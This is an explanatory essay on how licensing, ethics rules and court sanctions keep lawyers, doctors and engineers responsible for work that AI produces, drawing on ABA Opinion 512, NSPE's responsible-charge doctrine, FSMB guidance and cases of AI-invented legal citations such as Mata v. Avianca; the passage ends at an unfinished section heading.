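# How Professions and Scientific Communities Keep Human Judgment in Charge of Decisions That AI Can Make

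## Professions, licences and the control of decisions

A profession is an occupation that controls entry to its work, sets its own ethics code and disciplines its members. Medicine, law and engineering are the usual examples. Each reserves certain decisions for a qualified person. A doctor signs the prescription, a lawyer signs the court filing, and an engineer seals the drawings for a bridge. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now produce a prescription, a filing or a structural calculation. This reopens the questions of who may decide and who is responsible for a wrong decision, which the professions had mostly settled among people.

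Assistive AI produces output that a qualified person should judge before anyone acts on it, as when software marks a shadow on a scan and a radiologist decides whether it is a tumour. Autonomous AI produces output that takes effect without a qualified person judging that case. In an early example of autonomous AI, Utah allows the company Doctronic to let its software renew prescriptions by itself. Utah does this through a regulatory sandbox, a programme that waives rules for a company for a trial period. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects that this gave a machine an authority that people earn only through medical school, supervised practice and examinations.

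### How licence, code and discipline fit together

A licence is a state's permission to do work that is illegal without it. American state boards license doctors only after they have graduated from an accredited school, passed national examinations and trained under supervision. The states formally decide, but their boards rely on fairly similar requirements, and Bressman notes that national bodies oversee those requirements.

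A professional association usually writes the ethics code, which sets out what members owe to clients and the public, such as competence, confidentiality and openness about conflicts of interest. The association can do little more than expel a member, who may then go on working. Licensing makes the code enforceable, because a licensing board that finds a serious breach can suspend or revoke a member's permission to work. Practitioners hold many of the seats on these boards, so colleagues often judge the breach. Their penalties are one kind of peer sanction, which is any penalty from fellow members, from a lost reputation to a lost licence. Some professions also have rules about particular acts. In engineering, the rule of "responsible charge" requires a licensed engineer to direct and control the work that he or she seals.

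The features of a profession do not always occur together. Licences extend far beyond the professions, to barbers and pest control workers for example. *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality* (Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 21.7% of employed Americans were licensed in 2022. In Germany the state ran the examinations, so practitioners did not control entry the way English and American doctors did. Sociologists have tried to distinguish professions from other occupations by listing their typical features. *Professions as Science-Based Occupations* (Brante) sets out the weaknesses of such lists and proposes starting from the knowledge that professions use.

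### Abbott: who owns a task

In his 1988 book *The System of Professions*, Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, examined how occupations gain and lose control of tasks. His central term is jurisdiction, a profession's recognised claim to a kind of task. Abstract knowledge lets professions compete for jurisdictions. A later review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, quotes his view that "only professions expand their cognitive domain" by using such knowledge to take over new areas. An occupation that knows only its techniques cannot argue that a new problem is a case of something it already understands.

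Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis brings information about the client into the profession's body of knowledge, as when a doctor reads the heart tracing and blood tests of a patient with chest pain and classes the case as a heart attack. Treatment sends an instruction back out, such as to give a drug against clotting. Often the treatment follows from the diagnosis by rule. But if the patient also has a bleeding ulcer, which the drug would make worse, somebody has to reason from the diagnosis to a course of action, and this reasoning is inference.

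Abbott argues that a profession has a weak hold on tasks that need hardly any inference, which look routine and which lower-paid people can take over, and on tasks that are all inference, which look like guesswork. Cataloguing, for example, was an esoteric skill until librarians codified it, and the work then sank to a lower, clerical level of the occupation. Earlier machines mostly took over tasks that people had already reduced to rules. Current AI also handles many cases that nobody has reduced to rules, so difficulty alone probably protects a profession's jurisdiction less than Abbott could assume.

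His best-known example of a task moving from one profession to another is the care of personal troubles. In nineteenth-century America, people in despair or in failing marriages commonly went to a minister. Neurologists and then psychiatrists redescribed these troubles as disorders of the nerves and the mind, with names, causes and treatments. The clergy had no comparable diagnosis to offer, and in the twentieth century some ministers began to train in psychological methods. Psychotherapists eventually took over the task without any legislature taking it from the churches.

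Abbott held that professions press their claims in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, with results that can differ. A profession may keep its legal claim to a decision after it has stopped making that decision in practice. With AI, this would mean nominal review, in which a human formally reviews decisions but rarely changes them. The theory is better at showing where such contests occur than at predicting who will win, because, as the reviewer complains, it has a great many variables and no formula for weighting them. It also describes competition mainly between professions, whereas a software company that wants to write prescriptions may have no members to discipline and no licence that could be revoked.

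### Freidson's defence

Eliot Freidson, an American sociologist of medicine, thought clients could benefit from this competition, a claim Abbott does not make. Freidson's *Professionalism, the Third Logic* (2001) compares professionalism with two more familiar ways of organising work. In a market, consumers decide what gets done by what they buy, while managers in a bureaucracy decide through directives. Under professionalism, the people with the specialised knowledge organise and control the work themselves.

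Under each arrangement, a different person decides whether a machine's reading of a scan is good enough. A patient who pays out of pocket may well take the cheap reading, and a manager with a backlog may take the fast one. A radiologist can insist on a second look that nobody ordered or wants to pay for. Freidson therefore worried less about attacks on professionals' privileges than about threats to their ethical independence. By this he meant their freedom to resist when others want to use their knowledge for profit and efficiency without bringing its benefits to everyone in need.

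He offered this as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model for comparison with real arrangements, which are mixed. *Realising the 'third logic' in contemporary health care* (Martin, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018) describes professions whose influence has declined for decades inside systems that markets and managers dominate. The freedom to refuse benefits the public only if members of a profession use it on the public's behalf, and whether they do is an empirical question that an ideal type cannot answer.

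### The case that licensing closes a market

A less flattering account explains the same facts through the general concept of social closure, in which a group raises its rewards by restricting opportunities to a limited circle of eligible people. Harrits's *Professional Closure* takes this concept from the sociologist Frank Parkin. In 1977, Magali Sarfatti Larson applied a similar idea to professions, calling their rise a "professional project". *Professions and organizations* (Muzio and Kirkpatrick, 2011) summarises this project as the systematic attempt to turn scarce cultural and technical resources into secure social and financial rewards.

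In *Professions Today* (2018), Larson restates how professions gain markets sheltered from competition. Reformers replace apprenticeship with formal schooling under professional control. Recruits would not take this longer and harder path without the inducement of a sheltered market. Knowledge alone cannot provide that shelter, because rivals with less training can still charge less. So the reformers turn to the state, which guarantees that only people with the credential may sell the service. Larson also criticises her own earlier book for treating each profession as a single actor from the start, when somebody had to build that unity. This matters for claims about what "doctors" or "lawyers" want from AI, because an association's position may differ from its members'.

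In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) observed that legislatures say they license occupations to protect the public, yet the pressure to do so "invariably comes from members of the occupation itself" and rarely from customers whom a bad practitioner has cheated. Members of the occupation then run the licensing system. Friedman cited a survey by Walter Gellhorn, who found that 75 percent of American licensing boards consisted only of licensed practitioners. Such boards decide who may compete with their own members, though antitrust law now limits this power. Friedman chose medicine as his main example because he thought the case for licensing was strongest there, but he still opposed licensing doctors.

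If licences close a market, they should raise pay. In *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing*, Kleiner and Krueger (2008) used a Gallup survey to estimate that licensed workers earn a premium of about 15 percent, roughly the effect of belonging to a union. Later estimates are lower. Bae and colleagues compared wages from 1983 to 2019 in 22 occupations that every US state licenses with wages in all other occupations. Licensed workers earned $30.05 an hour against $21.73 for other workers, in 2019 dollars, but they also had far more education. In a regression of log wages that controlled for age, sex, race, education and union membership, the coefficient for licensed occupations was 0.079, a premium of about 8 percent. Other recent studies give 4 to 11 percent.

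The 8 percent average is a poor guide to what a surgeon gains from a licence, because it covers a very mixed group. Teachers and nurses make up about two-thirds of the licensed workers in the sample, which excludes the self-employed, including doctors, dentists and lawyers who own their practices. For the high-paying occupations, which include physicians, dentists, pharmacists and lawyers, the adjusted premium rose by about 0.1 log points, or roughly 10 percent, up to the early 1990s and mostly stayed there.

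A wage premium also does not prove that closure is the cause. Licensing could raise pay by keeping people out or by making those who get in better at the job, and Bae and colleagues allow for both. Brookings' *How occupational licensing matters for wages and careers* warns that the adjusted wage gap can overstate or understate the gain from the barrier itself, since licensed workers may differ in ways that surveys don't measure. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated the gains and losses to workers and customers. On average, licensing caused a loss equal to 12 percent of the occupation's surplus, the combined gain that workers and customers draw from it. Customers were willing to pay more for a licensed provider, which offset 80 percent of the rise in prices. Higher wages made up for only 60 percent of the cost of the required training, and workers bore 70 percent of the total loss.

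These results don't fully support either side. Customers seem to value what a licence certifies, and the typical entrant does not get rich from it. The clearest winners are probably practitioners already working when the requirements tighten, since new rules commonly exempt them from the extra training. Kleiner and Soltas also found that the effects look more favourable in occupations where licensing is more common. If that pattern extends to medicine and law, they would be better cases for licensing than the average suggests.

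The history of American medicine supports both accounts. In 1910 the Flexner Report, a survey of North American medical schools, exposed wide differences in the quality of training. Bressman credits it with the reforms that standardised medical education and protected patients from unproven practitioners. Over the following years many schools closed and fewer new doctors graduated, which a group trying to limit competition would also have wanted.

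### Scientific communities

Researchers control their field without a licence. Some experiments need a permit, such as those on animals or with radioactive material, but anyone may prove a theorem or analyse a dataset and announce the result. The scientific community controls whether others take notice. Editors and referees decide which papers are published. Colleagues assign credit through authorship, citation, prizes and jobs. Committees allocate grants, telescope time and access to laboratories and restricted data. Peer sanction here means a rejected paper, a retraction or a loss of trust.

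This control is weaker than a licence and easier to get around. Performing surgery without a licence is a crime, but a physicist rejected by every journal can still post the paper online, where others may notice if it is right. Scientific claims are also easier to check than professional services. Patients can seldom tell whether an operation was necessary, but other mathematicians can read a proof, and a computer can verify it if someone writes it in a formal language. A community that wants to keep people in charge of research therefore has to explain what a human author or referee contributes besides preventing wrong answers, such as understanding the result or taking responsibility for it. Doctors and lawyers sell services, whereas researchers' salaries depend on getting credit for their work, so scientists with something to protect from AI will often be protecting that credit.

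### Two readings of professional resistance

When a profession objects to an AI system, its members may be resisting on principle, because they believe that certain decisions need a person who understands the case and can be blamed, or that the tool is not yet safe. They may instead be resisting because the tool threatens their income, and citing safety because it is a more respectable reason. Freidson's defence leads us to expect the first motive, and Friedman's argument the second.

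The two readings differ on whether a profession's objections to an AI tool depend on who owns it. Imagine software that looks at a photograph of a mole and decides, without a doctor, whether the patient needs a biopsy. A technology company might sell it directly to the public, or dermatologists might own it and bill for every photograph. A missed melanoma is equally deadly in both cases. If dermatologists object on principle, they would object to both versions, and their objections would weaken only when the tool or the evidence for it improved. If they are protecting income, they would fight the company's version and accept their own, and in general their objections would fade once members owned such tools or could charge for using them.

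Motives are harder to judge in real cases because a profession often acquires a financial stake in a tool while the tool is improving. A change in the profession's position may therefore reflect new evidence, new revenue or both. Ownership can also matter for reasons other than money, since doctors who own a system may be able to inspect it, correct it and switch it off. It therefore matters whether a person still judges each case after the change of owner. If members drop that requirement as soon as they profit, their appeal to control was probably insincere. The strongest evidence comes from cases where principle and income conflict, such as when members turn down a profitable tool or defend human review that earns them nothing.

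Members may also be protecting more than their income. Larson began her research after hearing poorly paid architects, whom firms could lay off from one day to the next, reject a union as "unprofessional". Their idea of what a professional does worked against their own pay. Abbott likewise argues that a profession will defend a jurisdiction because that jurisdiction defines the profession, whatever the work pays. An objection that persists after a change of ownership therefore rules out the simplest explanation based on income, but it could still come from pride in the work or attachment to status.

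Which reading is right matters beyond the professions, because human influence over institutions may depend in part on people's power to withhold their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because of explicit controls such as voting, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour, the second kind of influence declines, even if no AI system tries to seize power. The paper concentrates on the economy, culture and the state but says that analogous arguments could apply to law and research. Professions show the same dependence on a smaller scale. For example, a hospital that cannot dispense a drug without a doctor's signature has to consider what doctors will refuse to sign. The paper's possible remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical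 decisions and cultural norms in favour of human agency. It expects these to serve "mostly as stopgaps", since the more value a restriction gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Professionals who earn money from autonomous AI would have that incentive too. The larger forecast is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The narrower claim about incentives does not need that assumption, and anyone can check it against what hospitals, law firms and journals are doing now.

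## Rules that make one person answer for the work

A licensing board can suspend a doctor, but it has no power over the software the doctor used. Boards and professional associations have therefore written most of their AI rules for the person who uses the system. The rules set out what that person must understand and check, and make them responsible for the result. They build on older rules about human help. Lawyers have long signed briefs their juniors drafted, and doctors act on results from laboratories they have never visited. Most professional bodies treat help from AI the same way, so their rules forbid less than one might expect.

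### What lawyers owe when they use AI

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct for lawyers, which states adopt with changes. Its ethics committee interprets these rules in formal opinions, which are advisory but influential. In July 2024 the committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The committee applied lawyers' existing duties to the use of these systems and created no new ones.

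The duty of competence does not require a lawyer to become an expert in AI, but the lawyer must reasonably understand what the particular tool can do and where it fails. The lawyer must also check the tool's work, though the committee set no fixed amount of checking because the right amount depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts need not necessarily read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller sample and found its summaries accurate. No qualified person then judges the summaries of the unread contracts, which comes close to autonomous AI within a lawyer's practice.

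The committee said lawyers may not rely on a tool alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that needs a lawyer's personal judgment. A tool may still draft the advice or the offer if a lawyer then judges it.

The duty of confidentiality matters most for tools that learn from what users type in, since one client's secrets could appear in an answer to somebody else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into such a tool. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough, because the client must understand the specific risk. Lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI if the client asks or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case, but they need not report every use.

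Managers at a law firm must also set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them and receive training. The committee also applied its earlier outsourcing advice to AI vendors, so a firm should find out, for example, how a vendor protects client data.

Under the duty of candour, lawyers must not make false statements to a court and must correct any they have made. Before filing a document, a lawyer must check any AI-written analysis and citations in it for invented cases, misstatements of law and omitted precedents that bind the court. Judges have fined lawyers who did not check.

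The committee also thought it conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use AI to do certain tasks competently. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) predicts that the technology will "evolve into an actual standard of basic competence". A lawyer who works without AI could then breach the same duty that now requires lawyers to check it.

### Newer rules for lawyers

Most later guidance takes the same approach. The Alabama opinion, for instance, holds that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put automated systems under the same supervision guideline as nonlawyers and vendors, and add a separate guideline for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision.

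Agentic systems are harder to treat like an assistant, because they can act before a lawyer has seen any output. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed advisory opinion with firmer limits. Under the proposal, AI agents should never negotiate claims or take depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), and lawyers should tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program. A Florida Bar committee is due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

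California's experience shows how hard it is to write a general duty to check. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider putting its AI guidance into the formal conduct rules. An early draft was broad enough that LawSites headlined its report *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The committee changed the draft after public comment. The version in State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires professional judgment about all inputs and outputs, but requires explicit verification only for the legal authorities that a lawyer cites. The verification duty is easier to enforce because anyone can look up whether a case exists, whereas professional judgment leaves no obvious record.

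The California legislature passed a law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and that takes effect in January 2027. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". Attorneys must take reasonable steps to verify AI output, and must disclose their use of generative AI to the court for all documents they submit. An attorney responsible for a court filing must also have personally verified every citation in it, including those that a human assistant found.

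How much this rule prohibits depends on what "delegate" means. Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) raised that question before the bill passed. The statute does not define the word, and it is plainly written for attorneys who use AI "to assist in the practice of law". *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) quotes the law firm Holland & Knight, whose lawyers think AI may help with research, drafting and correspondence while attorneys remain responsible for the legal judgment. On that reading, the statute is close to Opinion 512. The statute is stricter with arbitrators, the private judges whom parties choose to settle a dispute. They may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

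Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called the measure largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* partly agrees but argues that court rules and ethics opinions vary by place and are harder to enforce than a statute. A New York City Bar committee would prefer national consistency through the ABA's Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

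### The engineer's seal

An engineer's seal is an ink or electronic stamp with the engineer's name and licence number. Building authorities commonly refuse structural plans without one. Engineers who seal a drawing declare that they were in responsible charge of the work, which the model law that many American states draw on defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that the engineer must take an active part "from conception to completion". Under its position, engineers must make the engineering decisions themselves or supervise and control the people who do, and reviewing documents after somebody else has prepared them is not enough.

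The rule predates AI and also works against "plan stamping", in which an engineer in effect sells a seal to an unlicensed designer. A reviewer who sees only the finished drawing may confirm that a retaining wall would bear the stated load without learning that the designer guessed the soil conditions or never considered flooding. An engineer who helped set the assumptions is more likely to notice what is missing.

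NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the rule to AI in its opinion on Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In the case, Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review A's drafts had retired. A therefore entered the client's information into AI software A had never used and had it draft the report and the plans.

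Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client was broadly satisfied with the report, although it read as if two people had written it. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The board considered whether each use of AI was ethical and whether A should have told the client. It found the use of AI for the report partly ethical, because A was competent and had verified the text but had put the client's private information into an open system without permission and had left out technical citations. The board found that using AI for the plans was "not unethical per se", but that A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans. It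 compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should give the AI guidelines and constraints, challenge what it proposes, and accept a design only after understanding it.

The board concluded that A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. This seems inconsistent with the board's finding that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the rule on giving credit.

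The board also treated the report more leniently than the definition of responsible charge implies. AI drafted the report too, and after supplying the information and refining the prompts, A mainly checked the result. The board still held that this checking kept the report under A's "direction and control". It may expect less involvement in a written report than in a design, where an omission can injure someone. Or it may have mainly judged how well A checked each document, in which case the rule is less distinctive in practice than its wording suggests.

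Older cases support the board's view that software is acceptable but cannot supply competence. In Case 90-6, the board allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided design if they had directed and controlled the work. In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM whose advertisement promised that a customer who had never designed a highway could do so by clicking on a window. He then began to offer design services in a field in which he had no experience, which the board found unethical.

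### How far engineering boards go

State boards can make these expectations a condition of keeping a licence. North Carolina's board for engineers and surveyors set unusually demanding ones in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Engineers who use AI must oversee all input data, and should supervise the work in progress as well as the final product. They should keep records of inputs, outputs and validation that can demonstrate responsible charge, and should not use AI on projects where they lack established competence.

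Engineers in North Carolina must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Taken literally, this rule restricts AI to work that the engineer could have done anyway. For example, an AI program might compare ten thousand layouts for a bridge and find one that needs a fifth less steel. An engineer could confirm its strength with ordinary structural software, but might never have found the layout alone. The engineer can seal the design if reproducing the output means repeating the calculation, but probably can't if it means arriving at the same design independently. In that case, the public loses a cheaper bridge that is just as safe.

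Other engineering bodies are less strict. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors calls AI software a tool and notes that neither state law nor its own rules directly ban it. Cortis, Edman and colleagues wrote *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* for Engineers Europe, a body with national members across Europe. The note advises that engineers are personally responsible for signing off work and cannot delegate that responsibility to tools.

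In the European paper, the checks depend on the risk. If AI only tidies the text of a document, a basic review is enough. A technical summary needs a competent engineer to compare it with known data or standards. If AI influences a safety-critical design or a formal sign-off, engineers should trace the output to its sources, validate it formally and arrange an independent review. The paper treats AI output like any other external input, so a thorough check at the end could be enough. The requirement that engineers be involved throughout the work is therefore a feature of the American doctrine of responsible charge, and engineers elsewhere may not share it.

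### What doctors must be able to explain

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) accepts that these boards "do not regulate tools or technologies". The FSMB holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and says the physician should answer for any harm. It also says boards should look more closely at a doctor's use of AI as the tool's functions come closer to the practice of medicine.

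Doctors must have a reason for following or departing from an AI recommendation. A doctor who follows it should be prepared to explain why. Without a reason, even a treatment that works may fall below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent practitioner would do. A doctor who departs from it should record the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly.

FSMB adds that a doctor should generally reject the AI's advice only because following it would not meet the standard of care. This could give the AI more influence than FSMB intends. Two treatments are often both acceptable, and a doctor who prefers the one the AI did not recommend, perhaps from long experience with it, may struggle to justify that choice under this rule. Following the AI would then be safer for the doctor's licence.

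FSMB is more permissive than North Carolina's engineering board about "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow in detail. It does not want medical boards to ban them outright, because patients may benefit from them. The doctor need not retrace each step but should offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output, and explain why following or ignoring it meets the standard of care. That interpretation may be little more than a plausible story. The doctor's reasons for following or ignoring the output are more useful, since a doctor can test a recommendation against the patient's symptoms and the medical evidence without knowing how the software produced it.

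The same approach applies to paperwork and consent. Doctors who let AI write medical records must still review them, and poor record-keeping was already the basis for 6% of medical boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019. Doctors should also tell patients when and how they use AI, a broader duty to disclose than NSPE's board or Opinion 512 imposes.

FSMB's report is not binding (JD Supra), but the federation represents 71 boards that can discipline doctors. The New Mexico Medical Board (2025), for example, links to the report in its policy and holds licensees responsible for the care they provide with AI.

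This guidance assumes that a doctor receives a recommendation and decides what to do with it. But when Doctronic's software renews a prescription by itself in Utah, no doctor makes that decision. FSMB partly anticipated the problem in 2024, when it urged boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine so that they could keep overseeing those who provide care, "human or otherwise". In May 2026 it set up a workgroup on AI in medical practice, which will revisit the 2024 policy and focus on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

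### What the three professions permit

Suppose AI works overnight on a legal brief, a treatment plan and the design of a retaining wall, and a professional first sees each result in the morning. The lawyer may sign the brief after checking the law, the facts and the argument, but in California will have to tell the court about the AI. The doctor may adopt the treatment plan if there is a sound medical reason for it. Under NSPE's definition, the engineer may not seal the wall design after only a morning's review, however careful, because the engineer must have set the constraints beforehand and controlled the engineering decisions along the way.

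The difference may arise because other people examine the work at different times. An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to find errors in a brief within weeks. A fault in a wall may stay hidden until the wall collapses, so more depends on how the engineer produced the design.

Apart from this demand on engineers, the rules let professionals delegate most of the labour to software but hold them responsible if it goes wrong. This gives them a reason to check the work without ensuring they have time to do it. Opinion 512, FSMB's report and North Carolina's guidelines do not limit how many AI outputs one person may approve in a day. A doctor who signs two hundred AI-drafted notes has the same formal responsibility for each as a doctor who signs ten. Professionals could therefore sign everything as required while barely reviewing it.

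The arrangement is consistent with both explanations of professional resistance. Clients get someone who can lose a licence over a bad decision. Members of the profession may use AI to produce more work, while a company that offers the same output directly to the public risks a charge of practising without a licence.

### The people who build the systems

The developers of an AI system generally need no professional licence, even if engineers or doctors rely on its output. The Federation of State Medical Boards wants developers to design tools that medical boards can audit, but a board cannot punish a developer who refuses by revoking a licence, because the developer usually has none. A doctor may therefore answer to the board for an error that came from training data the doctor never saw. Product liability and safety regulation may still apply to the company, but neither makes a named individual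 answer to a professional board.

NSPE proposes to close this gap by holding people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to the same standards as licensed professional engineers. Responsibility would then extend to people who can correct a fault at its source, and a developer told to release an unsafe system could cite a professional duty to refuse.

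The proposal would also expand the work reserved for NSPE's members, which fits Friedman's observation that demands for licensing usually come from inside the occupation. Software developers have shown little interest in licensing so far. The national council that prepares American engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and decided to drop it after only 81 candidates took it over five sittings.

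It is also unclear which developers would need a licence. A dam's control system clearly affects public safety, but people may use the same general-purpose language model to draft a birthday message and a drainage plan. Hundreds of people may contribute to such a model, and none of them controls it the way an engineer controls a set of drawings. If NSPE applied its definition of responsible charge unchanged, it would be hard to find anyone who could honestly seal the model.

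## How breaches are punished

When a lawyer files an invented precedent, the other side will usually look the case up and tell the judge, but often nobody checks when a doctor accepts bad advice from software. The patient may recover anyway or never learn that the doctor used software. Courts have punished many lawyers over their use of AI since 2023, while few malpractice suits over medical AI have reached a judgment. Most of the evidence on doctors' legal risk therefore comes from older law and from experiments.

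### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in a New York federal court, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for helpful precedents, and it invented several. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without checking the cases. Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find them, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered copies. Mata's lawyers then filed copies whose text ChatGPT had also made up.

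In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. He relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports their argument. He punished the lawyers for failing to check the cases and for standing by them after others had questioned them. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake early. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help.

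The case made headlines around the world. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but lawyers kept making it.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of court decisions that involve AI "hallucinations", or made-up content. In May 2025 it held 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

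Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, apart from a few judicial decisions in which someone merely alleged AI use. The list therefore misses fakes that nobody noticed or that a lawyer corrected before the judge ruled. It also includes people who represent themselves and so cannot lose a licence. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) points out that Charlotin sells a citation checker, but the decisions are public, so anyone can check his entries.

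The count shows that the threat of punishment has not stopped the practice, but not whether the average AI user has become more or less careful, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Burton analysed 342 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 and found that 91% involved invented cases or citations. In most of the 342, the court had inferred the use of AI, often from the same false citation that constituted the offence.

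Specialist legal tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. Many use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches real documents and then writes an answer from them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools may do better, but a lawyer who pays for a professional product still has to look up the cases.

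### Fines, disqualification and suspension

The opponent or a judge's clerk usually discovers a breach when they cannot find a case the lawyer cited. The judge then orders the lawyer to explain. Depending on the answer, the judge may accept a correction, impose a fine, make the lawyer pay the other side's costs or remove the lawyer from the case. The judge can also refer the lawyer to the disciplinary authorities, who act more slowly but can take away the lawyer's licence.

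Many penalties are small. In one case described in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a judge wrote that ignorance of AI's risks was "no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course. He still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite AI fabrications in their filings, because they were right on the merits. This protects clients from losing because their lawyer was careless, but it also reduces the consequences for the lawyer.

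The largest fine Burton found was $31,100. It came from *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California in which two law firms worked on the same brief. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to the other, whose lawyers did not know AI had been used. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about a third of them were wrong. The retired judge overseeing the case wrote that the brief had at first persuaded him, and that he had nearly relied on its false authorities in an order.

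Later penalties went further. In the July 2025 case *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were no longer a deterrent. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar and made them show her order to their other clients and to the judges in their other cases. These sanctions probably cost a lawyer at a large firm far more than $31,100. In Oregon, a federal judge dismissed a client's claims in a family dispute over a winery after her lawyers filed briefs citing invented cases. The lawyers' fines and the other side's costs came to about $110,000 by early 2026.

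Suspensions are rarer and often involve dishonesty as well. In 2023, Colorado suspended a lawyer who had filed material that ChatGPT had made up and then blamed an intern. In 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer after finding defects in 57 of the 63 citations in his appeal brief. He had told the court that he uploaded the wrong draft. Disciplinary authorities have long treated lying to a judge as one of the worst things a lawyer can do, so these suspensions are weak evidence of how they would treat an honest lawyer who relied too much on AI.

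Some courts now include the duty to check citations in their rules. According to UNC Law Library, Florida amended its rules to require filers to verify that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

### When judges sign the errors

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal trial judges withdrew orders that AI had helped to write. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases, and a lawyer for the company pointed out the errors. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

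Senator Charles Grassley asked both judges for an explanation, and their replies became public in October 2025. Neals wrote that an intern had broken the rules of his chambers by using ChatGPT for research. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Neals then put his AI policy in writing, and Wingate added a second review of every draft.

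Neither judge received a fine like those judges impose on lawyers, and a lawyer who blamed an intern for an unchecked brief would probably get little sympathy. There is some reason to treat judges differently, since they can correct their orders and the parties can appeal. But an order binds people as soon as a judge signs it, whereas a brief is only a request.

Invented cases can end up in a court order even when the judge doesn't use AI. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the husband's lawyer drafted an order for the trial judge, as American lawyers often do, and it relied on cases that did not exist. The judge signed it after only nominal review, a habit much older than AI. In June 2025 Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

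### What colleagues think of AI users

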